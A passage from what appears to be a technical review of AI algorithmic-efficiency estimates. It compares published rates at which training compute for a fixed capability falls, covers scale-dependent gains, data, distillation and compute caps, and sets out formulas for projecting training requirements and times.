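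Missing data may bias the estimates in either direction. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but it has no good public compute estimate, so the trend line starts at Grok 3 and is steeper as a result. The critic expected missing closed models to lower the measured rate more often than they raise it, because efficient models without compute estimates are left out.

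Errors in the compute estimates are less balanced, because the method picks the lowest value at each date. An estimate that is much too low sets the trend, while one that is much too high usually has no effect unless it belongs to the first model to reach a capability level. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because Epoch's database had estimates for Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B that he now considers wrong. He corrected them, but the chance that at least one model's estimate is far too low grows as more models are released each year.

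At the lowest levels (5, 10, 15 and 20), the lines start with GPT-4, although weaker models surely reached at least the lowest of these first. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, scored 8.3 but has no compute estimate. Artificial Analysis also estimated some older models' scores instead of testing the models. When Scher used only models from July 2024 onward, most of which the company had tested itself, the median was 17× and the weighted mean 71×, so the estimated scores don't seem to cause the high rates.

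### What the scores and the compute figures leave out

The critic thought that newer models were more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks or to have had the questions in their training data. The index also includes tasks that require using software tools, which almost nobody trained models to do in 2023. Both factors would make older models look worse than they were for most purposes.

To measure the size of this effect, the Rosetta Stone paper divided recent benchmarks into those on which a leading developer had publicly reported a score and those on which none had, then estimated each model's capability separately on the two sets. Estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, but random divisions often produced a gap as large. Even if the whole 0.12 came from tuning, it would be equivalent to multiplying compute by about e^(0.12/0.168), or 2. This one-off gain would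 matter in a comparison over a few months, but it can't explain a rate of 16× sustained over two years. The test would not detect contamination that affected both sets equally.

The objection about reasoning models is harder to settle with data. A model that thinks for longer does better on the benchmarks without any extra training compute, so some of the apparent saving is compute that has moved from training to use. Scher counted each reasoning model at its highest effort. He replied that the cost of use is usually small compared with the budget of anyone who might do harm, and cited a study in which AI systems developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The critic agreed that a catastrophic task would be worth the cost at today's prices, but argued that the cost of use does matter for most economically useful tasks. A forecaster can count the saving when estimating how soon a developer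 could finish training a model with a given ability, since that depends on training compute. Estimating when someone could run a thousand copies of the model requires adding the compute for use.

Distillation raises a similar question about which compute to count. Scher includes distilled models because existing models will normally be available to help train later ones, though he notes exceptions such as Anthropic's reported decision to cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. The Rosetta Stone paper excludes them from its main estimate of 6× a year. Including them lowers the estimate to 5×, so the choice makes little difference there. But developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation, so some distilled models probably remained in the data that was meant to exclude them.

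Even so, the critic considered 3× a year too low for catch-up progress and found the slopes of 16× to 26× at several levels reasonable, or perhaps slightly high, for the fall in the cost of reaching a benchmark score. Scher's best estimate, which takes the earlier literature into account, is about 20× a year rather than 60×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Epoch AI's Ho counted all training compute, including post-training, and settled on about 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He adds that his number might change from day to day.

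### The forecasts for September 2026

Scher and the critic each predicted the least compute that would be used to train any model that scored at least 65 on the index by 29 September 2026. They started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 and was trained with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Forecaster | Central forecast | 80% interval | Implied efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20× (2× to 200×) |
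| Critic | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 | 13× (4× to 63×) |

The two forecasts are much closer than the dispute that led to them would suggest. The critic's whole interval lies inside Scher's, so most plausible outcomes would have been consistent with both. The critic also said that the forecast was about benchmark scores and that true catch-up progress was probably slower.

The forecasts can't be settled as written, because Artificial Analysis changed the index before the deadline. VentureBeat reported that the top models scored 50 or below on version 4.0, so a score of 65 no longer meant what it had in 2025. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1, with three harder evaluations, one fewer evaluation overall and more weight on multi-step tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a later version, 5.0.1, which combines nine evaluations.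 Scores on sites that copy the company's data show how far the scale has moved, with Design for Online's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp* listing the model at 32.9 and LLMBase's *V3.2 Exp (Reasoning)* listing it at 25.4.

The starting score of 65.9 may also be wrong. LLMBase lists ten benchmark scores for the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and they average 57. If these are the same ten tests, the model had never reached 65, and both forecasters measured from the wrong baseline. LLMBase is a secondary copy, so its scores don't prove this. Even if the baseline is wrong, Scher's yearly rates would hardly change, because the weighted mean excludes the affected levels and the median moves only from 1.21 to 1.22 orders of magnitude.

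Someone could still test the forecasts by running the old ten benchmarks on small models from 2026. Another option is Epoch's capability index, a rescaled version of the Rosetta Stone index. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scores 144 on it, according to Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp*, so the test would be to find the least compute used to train a model that reached 144 by the deadline. Epoch's index has the advantage of keeping old and new models on one scale. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, switched to it in November 2026 because version 5 of the other index had new scores only for the newest models. But a result on Epoch's index would answer a slightly different question from the one the forecasters had in mind.

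### What falling prices add

Prices are easy to observe and require no estimate of training compute, so they offer a partly independent check. Scher applied his method to the price per token for a fixed score and found that it fell by a median of 37× a year, with a weighted mean of 82×. Epoch researchers found rates between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the benchmark and the performance level.

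The price per token is a poor measure once models reason at length. If the price per token falls 37-fold but the model uses seven times as many tokens, roughly the ratio between the two Qwen models, the price of the whole task falls only about fivefold. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) therefore measured the price of running the whole benchmark, and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by 5× to 10× a year for leading models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

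To isolate the effect of better methods, Gundlach and colleagues used only open models. Any company can host these, so shrinking profit margins should distort the trend less. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3× a year. As a rough comparison, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 5× to 10× by 1.49 gives 3.4× to 6.7×, so hardware alone doesn't account for the drop to about 3×.

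The 3× estimate measures how much cheaper models became to run. Developers can make a model cheaper to run by training a small one for much longer than usual, which takes more training compute. Epoch researchers estimate that using one to two orders of magnitude more compute in training can reduce the compute needed to run a model by one order of magnitude. Prices can therefore fall while the training requirement stays the same or even rises. This weakens the argument in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which treats the 3× estimate's agreement with older pre-training estimates as support for both. Scher takes the price evidence as a small reason to favour rates below 20× to 60×, and that weight seems about right.

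### Estimates from later in 2026

Papers from the second half of 2026 mostly reuse these numbers. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3× to 60× a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October, takes its baseline from four existing estimates, including the older results for language models and images.

Epoch AI's newer trend data allow a rough update of the Rosetta Stone calculation. Its dashboard for November 2026 shows the best models gaining 14 points a year on its index since September 2024, and frontier training compute growing 5× a year since 2020. Epoch scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On the Rosetta Stone scale those two models are 0.68 or 0.84 units apart, depending on which of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet Epoch means, so 14 points equal about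 0.48 or 0.59 units. With k = 0.168, growth in compute accounts for 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units a year. The remaining 0.21 to 0.32 units imply an efficiency factor of about 3.4× to 6.6× a year. With the k from Llama 3.1, the same data give roughly 11× to 27×. Adding a year of new models has barely changed the central estimate, and k is still the main source of uncertainty.

There is little sign so far that AI assistance has sped up efficiency gains. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at records from public contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun and a similar one in image recognition. Language models contributed to some of the recent records, but neither series shows a clear change in slope.

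### The estimates side by side

The "Secret Sauce" study helps explain why careful researchers get such different rates. Over its sample period, improvements shared by all developers raised compute efficiency by only 7.5×, while the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by up to 8,000×. If the period were three years, those totals would average about 2× and 20× a year. The larger number also includes the advantages of individual developers and models, and a trend line through the most efficient models includes those advantages in full.

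For catch-up progress on benchmarks, 10× to 20× a year is a reasonable central range. Scher's median, the direct check in the Rosetta Stone paper and the judgements of all three forecasters fall in or very near it. The 60× figure is possible but depends too heavily on one level of one index to be the central estimate. For frontier progress, the evidence suggests a lower rate, roughly between 3× and 10× a year. The table shows efficiency factors per year, with the published interval or range where there is one.

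| Source | Data | Method | Quantity measured | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image models, 2012 to 2019 | Least compute at a fixed accuracy | Catch-up, one task | 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image models, about a decade | Equation with a time term | Pre-training efficiency | 2.5× (1.4× to 8×) |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012 to 2023 | Scaling law with a time term | Pre-training efficiency | 3× (1.5× to 64×) |
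| Rosetta Stone, main estimate | 38 benchmarks, k from 12 Llama models | Trend in b among the most capable models | Frontier | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| Rosetta Stone, highest b | Same | Trend in b among the most efficient models | Between frontier and catch-up | 9× (3× to 40×) |
| Rosetta Stone, regression | Same benchmarks, all models with compute estimates | Regression on compute and date | Average over all models | 20× (7× to 40×) |
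| Rosetta Stone, direct check | Same benchmarks | Least compute within a capability band | Catch-up | 10× (2× to 400×) |
| Scher, median | Artificial Analysis index, 2023 to 2025 | Least compute at each index level | Catch-up | 16× |
| Scher, weighted mean | Same | Same | Catch-up | 57× |
| Scher, judgement | Own analysis and earlier literature | Informal | Catch-up | 20× (2× to 200×) |
| Scher's critic, forecast | Scher's data | Informal | Catch-up on one index | 13× (4× to 63×) |
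| Epoch AI (Ho), judgement | Earlier literature | Informal | All training compute | 10× (2× to 50×) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of open models | Price per benchmark run, less hardware gains | Efficiency in use | 3× |

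## Checking whether the trend can be extended

A past rate is a good guide to the future only while its causes persist. The compute needed for a given capability has fallen because larger training runs get more out of certain methods, training data has improved, followers can learn from the outputs of stronger models, and researchers have had more compute for experiments every year. Any of these causes could weaken or strengthen independently, and some don't apply to every developer.

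### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Trend estimates usually assume that a better method saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They describe each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, written here as g(C). A developer using the new method needs C/g(C) FLOP to match what the old method achieves with C FLOP. An improvement is scale-independent if g is the same at every C, and scale-dependent if g rises with C.

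The team first ran ablations, experiments that swap one part of a complete model for another version of that part. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each resulting model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Part | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function, which shapes each unit's output | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Position encoding, which marks each token's place in the text | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44× |
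| Normalisation, which keeps internal values in a stable range | After each block | Before each block | 1.87× |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting the parameters | SGD | AdamW | 1.67× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root | Cosine | Under 1.05× |

These gains don't simply multiply. Reverting four parts of the transformer at once made it 1.33 times less efficient, whereas multiplying the losses from reverting each part separately gives a factor of 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that an old part works worse in a modern model than it did alongside other parts from its own generation.

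They then trained models of many sizes to see whether the gains change with scale. They compared transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) of 1.6 to 20.5 million. LSTMs were a leading design for language models before the transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a transformer relates the tokens in a passage to one another directly. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4, which takes more compute to reach. However, the modern transformer's lead over a version with older parts hardly changed with scale.

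The gain grows because the two designs improve at different rates as compute increases. Leaving out the part of the loss that no model can remove, the LSTM's loss falls roughly as aC^(−α) and the transformer's as bC^(−β). Setting the two losses equal and solving for the saving gives

g(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β).

If α and β are equal, the gain is constant. The transformer has the larger exponent, so its gain rises with compute. Suppose 1 − α/β is 0.2. Each tenfold increase in C then raises the gain by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6. A method that cuts compute tenfold on a 10^26 FLOP run would then cut it only about fourfold on a 10^24 FLOP run, so a forecaster can't assume that a small project will get the same saving as the largest runs.

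The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended adding relatively little data as compute grows. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found, using a model called Chinchilla, that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach's team assumed the Chinchilla equation was correct and calculated, without running experiments, how much compute a developer wastes by following the older advice. The waste is small at the sizes Kaplan studied and grows beyond them, but it stays below tenfold across much of the range developers use. It is unclear how many developers followed the older advice.

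Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a gain of 352× from replacing LSTMs with transformers and 3.7× from the rebalancing. Everything else in the calculation contributes a further factor of about 2.6, including 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The combined gain is about 3,360×. The first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of it on a log scale.

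### The same history at constant compute

If the main efficiency gains rise with compute, much of the measured progress came from larger compute budgets rather than a steady supply of new ideas. The first version of the MIT paper, from November 2025, estimated a total gain over an LSTM of 21,400× from 2017 to 2025, with compute growing as it did historically. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, compares this with the gain at a constant 10^18 FLOP.

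| Compute per training run | Total gain, 2017 to 2025 | Efficiency factor per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows along the historical path | 21,400× | 3.5× | 6.7 months |
| Stays at 10^18 FLOP | 155× | 1.9× | 13.2 months |

The contrast is more reliable than the exact numbers, which have changed between versions of the paper. The first version gives a gain of about 20× at 10^18 FLOP, compared with 155× in the current one. The current figure is more plausible, because the first version also measured a 26× gap between LSTMs and transformers in much smaller runs. For the total gain along the historical path, the first version, whose largest LSTM had 11.2 million parameters, gives 6,930× for 2023, about twice the current figure.

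The halving times also depend on the starting date. Researchers already had LSTMs of this kind in 2012. If we spread the same gains over the 13 years from 2012 to 2025, the halving times become about 11 and 21 months.

Almost all of the 155× gain comes from the switch to transformers. The remaining gains at that scale are roughly 1.3× from the newer parts and 2× from mixture-of-experts, which together make about 2.7× in eight years, or 13% a year.

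The rate therefore depends on the model from which the measurement starts. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers trained with ever more compute. Their measured efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2× relative to ordinary transformers. A developer who wants to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is starting from a mixture-of-experts transformer, so a rate that includes the switch from LSTMs is little help in estimating how much compute that developer will save.

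There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this one study. The team had the resources for only small experiments, and Epoch AI's Ho points out that the team extrapolated the results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Better settings might also have improved the LSTMs, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs.

Forethought adds that the study may understate the role of scale. The study treats the gain from mixture-of-experts as a constant 2×, but one later paper estimates 7× at 10^22 FLOP and another estimates 20× at 10^20 FLOP. In both papers, the gain keeps rising with compute.

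Post-training is harder to judge. Developers train reasoning models mainly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds, so it probably helps large models more. Nobody has measured this relationship as cleanly as the one between scale and pre-training loss. Some methods may even become less useful with scale. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering the training data helps small runs, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter.

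Scale can't explain the fast catch-up rates measured since 2023, though. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction were already public by then, and the later models on Scher's trend lines used less compute than the earlier ones.

### Better data

Ho thinks that most software progress may be progress in data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved 10× a year, theirs should differ by a factor of about a million, yet their designs are fairly similar. The data changed much more, as developers moved from largely uncurated web pages to heavily processed text, much of it generated by other models and aimed at the tasks developers want a model to do well. Ho also notes that Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement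 learning.

This also fits recent history better than scale-dependence does. Ho observes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, as one would expect if data was getting better. But he isn't convinced that better data is enough to explain the rate of progress. Some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

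If data is the main cause, whether the trend continues depends on whether developers can keep finding or making better data.

### What people count as algorithmic progress

Steven Byrnes divides the subject differently in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He says that he has no experience of training language models and that he wrote the post quickly, so his numbers are best treated as informed guesses. He distinguishes five kinds of improvement:

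- **Changes to the core learning method**, such as architectures and optimisers. Apart from the transformer itself, he thinks these have brought less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year.
- **Ways to handle longer texts.** Early transformers needed too much memory to process long passages. Byrnes thinks the solutions are very important but doesn't know how to put a number on them.
- **Tuning for particular hardware.** Engineers can make a crude first version run perhaps 20 times faster, but there is a ceiling because utilisation can't exceed 100%.
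- **Better data**, including distillation.
- **New abilities**, such as following instructions, reasoning at length and handling images, which don't translate neatly into an amount of compute saved.

The hardware category can easily lead to double counting. In Byrnes's example, a company buys more chips and its utilisation falls from 60% to 40% because the chips spend more time waiting for one another. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%. The company might call this a 1.5× algorithmic gain, but an outsider sees unchanged utilisation on a larger computer. Byrnes suspects that Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of about 4× a year includes gains like this. A forecaster who uses that rate in a training-time calculation and also counts the added chips at 60% utilisation counts the same improvement twice.

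Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a recent small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat costs $73, a fall of about 600× in seven years. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for 6×, better learning methods for 5×, hardware tuning for 2.5× and better data for 8×. Only the methods and data reduce the number of FLOP needed, together by 40×, or 1.7× a year, while the cost fell by 2.5× a year. The split is a guess, but it shows how much faster training costs can fall than the FLOP count, which is the trend a compute forecast needs.

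### Why followers see a faster fall

Distillation makes the compute needed for a given capability appear to fall faster for a developer who comes second. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, and a year later a follower uses that model's outputs to train an equally capable one with 10^24 FLOP. A comparison of the two runs would show a tenfold fall. But the follower's model depended on both runs, which together took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, plus the compute used to generate the outputs.

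A developer without access to the first model would save compute only through better methods and other data. If those cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 over the year, the developer would need 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times as much as the follower.

The follower's advantage can continue as long as better teacher models appear. Byrnes believes that small models keep passing old thresholds because the frontier models they learn from keep improving. If developers stopped building stronger models, followers could still learn from the existing ones, but further savings from this source would probably dwindle. Some followers could also lose this source abruptly if companies restricted access to their best models.

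### Limits on compute

Finding efficiency gains also takes compute, because researchers need it to test ideas. Barnett's catalogue of innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 gives some idea of how much. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware.

| Innovation | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) | Hardware speed (FLOP/s) |
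|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 9.0 × 10^18 | 2.3 × 10^13 |
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10^19 | 8.5 × 10^13 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of the transformer | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 × 10^15 |
| ZeRO, a way to spread training over many chips | Negligible | 5.0 × 10^16 |

"Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer, used a single machine with eight NVIDIA P100 chips. Eight H100s at 40% utilisation could repeat all of the paper's experiments in about three and a half hours.

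Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations researchers could have developed under strict limits. Capping total operations at the level of GPT-2's training run would have ruled out about half of them, and so would capping hardware at eight H100s. The two caps affect different work, since nine of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations, but some of those, like ZeRO, needed many chips at once.

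These estimates could be wrong in either direction. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work to confirm that a method still works in large runs. He also had no data on methods that closed laboratories keep secret. But researchers under a cap would probably use their compute more carefully than the researchers he studied did. The requirement also rose 2.5× a year among innovations that used a significant number of operations. If that continues to 2028, the median will be around 10^24 FLOP, and looser caps would then start to slow research as well.

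The catalogue gives every innovation equal weight, although some bring much larger benefits than others. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to methods that bring little or no benefit at small scale. He and his colleagues tested several methods on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, and the three whose benefits don't depend on scale together gave a gain of only 3.5×. He concludes that the most valuable ideas needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, so hardware controls would slow the discovery of such ideas.

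The MIT experiments support only part of this argument. The transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM even at the easiest loss target tested, so researchers didn't need a large computer to notice that it was better. The Chinchilla correction fits Josephson's account more closely. The mistake did little harm in small runs, and Byrnes points out that finding it took a series of very expensive runs. A cap might therefore allow researchers to invent the next transformer but stop them from learning how best to scale it, or from getting most of its benefit.

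Forethought argues that if most gains need larger runs, a fixed cap on training runs will stay effective for longer than a rate of 3× a year suggests, and governments will have less need to restrict research. An agreement that tries to slow research but lets training runs keep growing will probably be less effective than its designers expect, because scale-dependent methods show larger benefits and become easier to discover as runs grow.

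Past rates of efficiency improvement at constant compute may be a poor guide to what researchers will find at scales they haven't reached yet. Forethought acknowledges that larger training runs could make a richer set of improvements possible than smaller ones did, in which case progress could be fast even if compute later stopped growing.

### If compute grows more slowly

Growth in compute could also slow without any agreement, because companies can't increase their spending at the same rate forever. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how such a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

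In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by efficiency. Researchers improve efficiency by running experiments, and each further gain may be harder to find than the last. The rate of change is proportional to A^(1−β)E^λ, where A is efficiency, E is experimental compute, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and λ measures the benefit of more experiments. (This β has nothing to do with the transformer's exponent.) In the long run, the model gives

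growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E.

If efficiency A improves by a factor of f each year, its logarithmic growth rate is ln f. If the logarithmic growth rate of experimental compute halves, ln f halves and f falls to its square root, so an efficiency gain of 10× a year becomes 3.2×, and 3× becomes 1.7×. If experimental compute stops growing, efficiency still improves for a while, but the yearly gain shrinks toward zero.

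Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. AI systems that complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would arrive seven years later than on the existing trend.

The evidence for the model is limited. If the model is right, the time horizon should rise with training compute in the same way across model families. This held fairly closely in the two families tested, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, with some levelling off at the top. The model also treats the historical doubling time of about seven months as constant. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which is hard to explain with a strictly proportional model unless growth in compute sped up just as much.

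The forecast also assumes that research labour is never the bottleneck, which rules out a large speed-up from AI systems doing research. When Whitfill and colleagues added human labour to the model, halving the growth of compute slowed the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

### AI systems that speed up research

The same extension shows how AI assistance could change the efficiency factor. Using estimates for OpenAI, it gives a labour share of 0.67 and a value of 0.95 for λ/β. The long-run efficiency factor is then approximately

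f = e^0.31 × l^0.64

where e is the factor by which experimental compute grows each year (not the base of natural logarithms) and l is the factor by which research labour grows. With compute growing 4× a year and staff growing 1.6×, f is about 2.1×. If AI systems made the effective amount of research labour grow 10× a year, f would rise to about 6.7×. A single doubling of research labour, with no further growth, would eventually make training about 1.6 times as efficient and then have no lasting effect on the rate. The exponents are very uncertain, but the calculation shows why a permanently faster trend needs AI assistance that keeps improving.

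Such improvement could lead to further improvement, since more efficient training produces AI systems that are better at research. People model this with a number called the returns to research, r. Each doubling of total research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r, and if r is above 1, fully automated research keeps accelerating. Ho reports that some published estimates of r are above 1 and others are below it.

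Ho sees two opposing errors in these estimates of r. Many of them assume that efficiency improves only 3× a year. If the true rate is 10×, research effort has been more productive than they suggest and r should be higher. But they also credit research with gains that came from larger training runs, which makes r too high. Ho expects compute to be a strong bottleneck and thinks runaway acceleration is less likely than he did before. He still gives about a 15% chance to something like a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year once AI systems automate AI research.

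Evidence from 2026 doesn't yet justify a higher rate. The contest records that METR examined show no clear acceleration so far. AI companies' figures for how much code or research their models produce don't show how much that work reduces the compute needed to train the next model.

### Which rate to use

The table gives a starting rate for each forecasting question, based on the ranges in the earlier sections and the causes discussed here. All the rates except the one for prices measure only the fall in FLOP, so a forecaster should account for faster chips and higher utilisation separately.

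| Forecasting question | Starting rate per year | What has to remain true |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute will a developer need to match an existing model's benchmark scores, if it can learn from stronger models? | 10× to 20× | Stronger models keep appearing and the developer can train on their outputs |
| How much will a developer need if it can't learn from stronger models? | 3× to 10×, near the low end if it also lacks good data | The developer can still use new methods found elsewhere |
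| How much will better methods and data add to the most capable models? | 3× to 10× | Training and experimental compute keep growing at about the past rate |
| How much will they add if growth in compute halves? | 1.7× to 3.2× | AI systems don't make up for the missing experiments |
| How much will better architectures and optimisers save in a small run of fixed size? | 1.1× to 1.3× | Nobody finds another improvement as large as the transformer |
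| How fast will the price of running a model with a given score fall? | 5× to 10× | Hardware keeps getting cheaper and developers keep training smaller models for longer |

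## Projecting the requirement and converting it into training time

Once a forecaster has chosen a rate, they need two more numbers to estimate the length of a training run: the compute needed today to train a model of the chosen ability, and the speed of the developer's computer. Outsiders usually have to estimate both.

### The starting value

Forecasters can estimate training compute by counting operations, as 6 × parameters × training tokens, or by working from the hardware and the training time. Epoch AI prefers counting operations when a developer has published enough details, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilisation.

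Estimates of training compute can be too high if they count all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token, so using all 30 billion in the formula would overestimate its compute about tenfold.

Lookup tables cause a smaller error. A language model's lookup tables store a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Those numbers count as parameters, but looking them up takes almost no arithmetic. Epoch AI calculated the training compute of the 2017 transformer layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. That model has 213 million parameters and trained on 300,000 batches of 25,000 tokens, so the short formula gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, which is 37% too high. Leaving out the 62 million parameters in the lookup tables lowers the estimate to 6.8 × 10^18 FLOP. In large models,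 these tables hold a much smaller share of the parameters.

The formula also leaves out the computation that relates each token to the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. In a standard transformer, this adds a fraction of roughly n/(12d) to the formula's total, where n is the number of tokens the model reads at once and d is its width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. For a model with a width of 8,192, this adds about 8% when it reads 8,192 tokens at once and 133% when it reads 131,072.

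The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how companies should calculate training compute under the EU's AI Act, recommend the short formula only for models that are large relative to the length of the text. But their footnote compares the length of the text with the number of parameters, a test that practically every language model passes. It should compare the length of the text with the model's width instead.

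The hardware method works for any kind of model, as long as someone has reported the chips used and the training time. If the number of chips changed during the run, the forecaster calculates each period separately and adds the results. Utilisation is usually the weakest input. Epoch AI's analysis of what drives training compute included utilisation estimates for only 22 models, and these showed a slight upward trend. Epoch AI has recommended assuming 30% for language models when no better estimate is available, while the European Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples.

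The hardware method can be far off. In one of the European Commission's examples, the developer of a one-billion-parameter language model reported 370,000 H100-hours. At 989 teraFLOP/s and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a model of that size takes about 6 × 10^9 FLOP per token, so that much compute would be enough for about 110 trillion tokens, three times as many as for any other language model in the examples. Either the chips ran at far below 50% utilisation or the hours include other work, such as running a larger teacher model. Anyone who has enough information for both methods should use both.

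The guidelines allow companies an error of 30% when they estimate their own compute. Outsiders have to accept much larger errors. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three classes, each with a 90% interval:

- "Confident" estimates should be within a factor of 3 of the truth in either direction. An estimate stays in this class if the only guess is a typical utilisation.
- "Likely" estimates should be within a factor of 10. MedBERT, a medical language model, trained on one V100 for a week, but its developers didn't report the number format, which could change the result by a factor of 4.
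- "Speculative" estimates should be within a factor of 31. The one for GPT-4 relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

For a run that should take 44 days, an error of a factor of 3 means anything from 15 to 132 days.

The companies behind the leading closed models of 2026 don't publish parameter counts, token counts or chip-hours, so there are no reliable public estimates of these models' training compute. Forecasters can guess it from benchmark scores. Epoch AI fits a curve of scores against compute for models with known compute, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the closed model's score. For the leading language models of 2024, it fitted the curve only to models about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or more so. These estimates depend on an assumption about the closed model's efficiency, so they can't be used as evidence about efficiency.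 Epoch AI advises leaving them out of studies that relate benchmarks to compute. An open model like DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is a safer starting point, even if it is somewhat less capable than the best closed ones.

### What to count

Which compute to include in the total depends on the question. A regulator needs a rule that companies can apply consistently, while someone estimating how long a secret project would take needs to count all the compute the developer has to use. The table compares the European Commission's rules with what a developer starting from nothing would need.

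| Compute for | Part of the EU total? | Necessary when starting from nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes |
| Post-training | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including discarded samples | Only if the developer uses such data |
| Training a teacher model | No | Only for distillation, and not if a suitable model is available |
| Training reward models, which score answers during post-training | No | For some kinds of post-training |
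| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No | Usually, though published results reduce the amount |
| Testing the finished model | No | No |

Synthetic data can take more compute to generate than to train on. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If a developer generates ten samples for each one it keeps, using a model as large as the one being trained, it uses about 20 FLOP per parameter to generate each token it keeps, over three times what training on that token takes. A forecaster who counts only the final training run would miss most of that project's compute.

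To cover a whole project, the forecaster should multiply the 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of DeepSeek's final run by a factor that accounts for the project's other computing. If experiments, failed runs and data generation double the total, a project with one exaFLOP/s will need 88 days of computing instead of 44, spread over however long the research takes.

### Projecting the requirement

With C₀ as the starting value and f as the efficiency factor, the requirement after t years is

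C(t) = C₀ / f^t.

For a period in months, t is the number of months divided by 12. If the rate changes from year to year, the forecaster divides the requirement by each year's factor in turn, so a year at 20× followed by a year at 3× reduces it by a factor of 60.

The table applies the formula to DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The 3× column uses the older rate for pre-training, and the other columns use rates from studies of more recent models.

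| Date | 3× a year | 10× a year | 20× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^24 |
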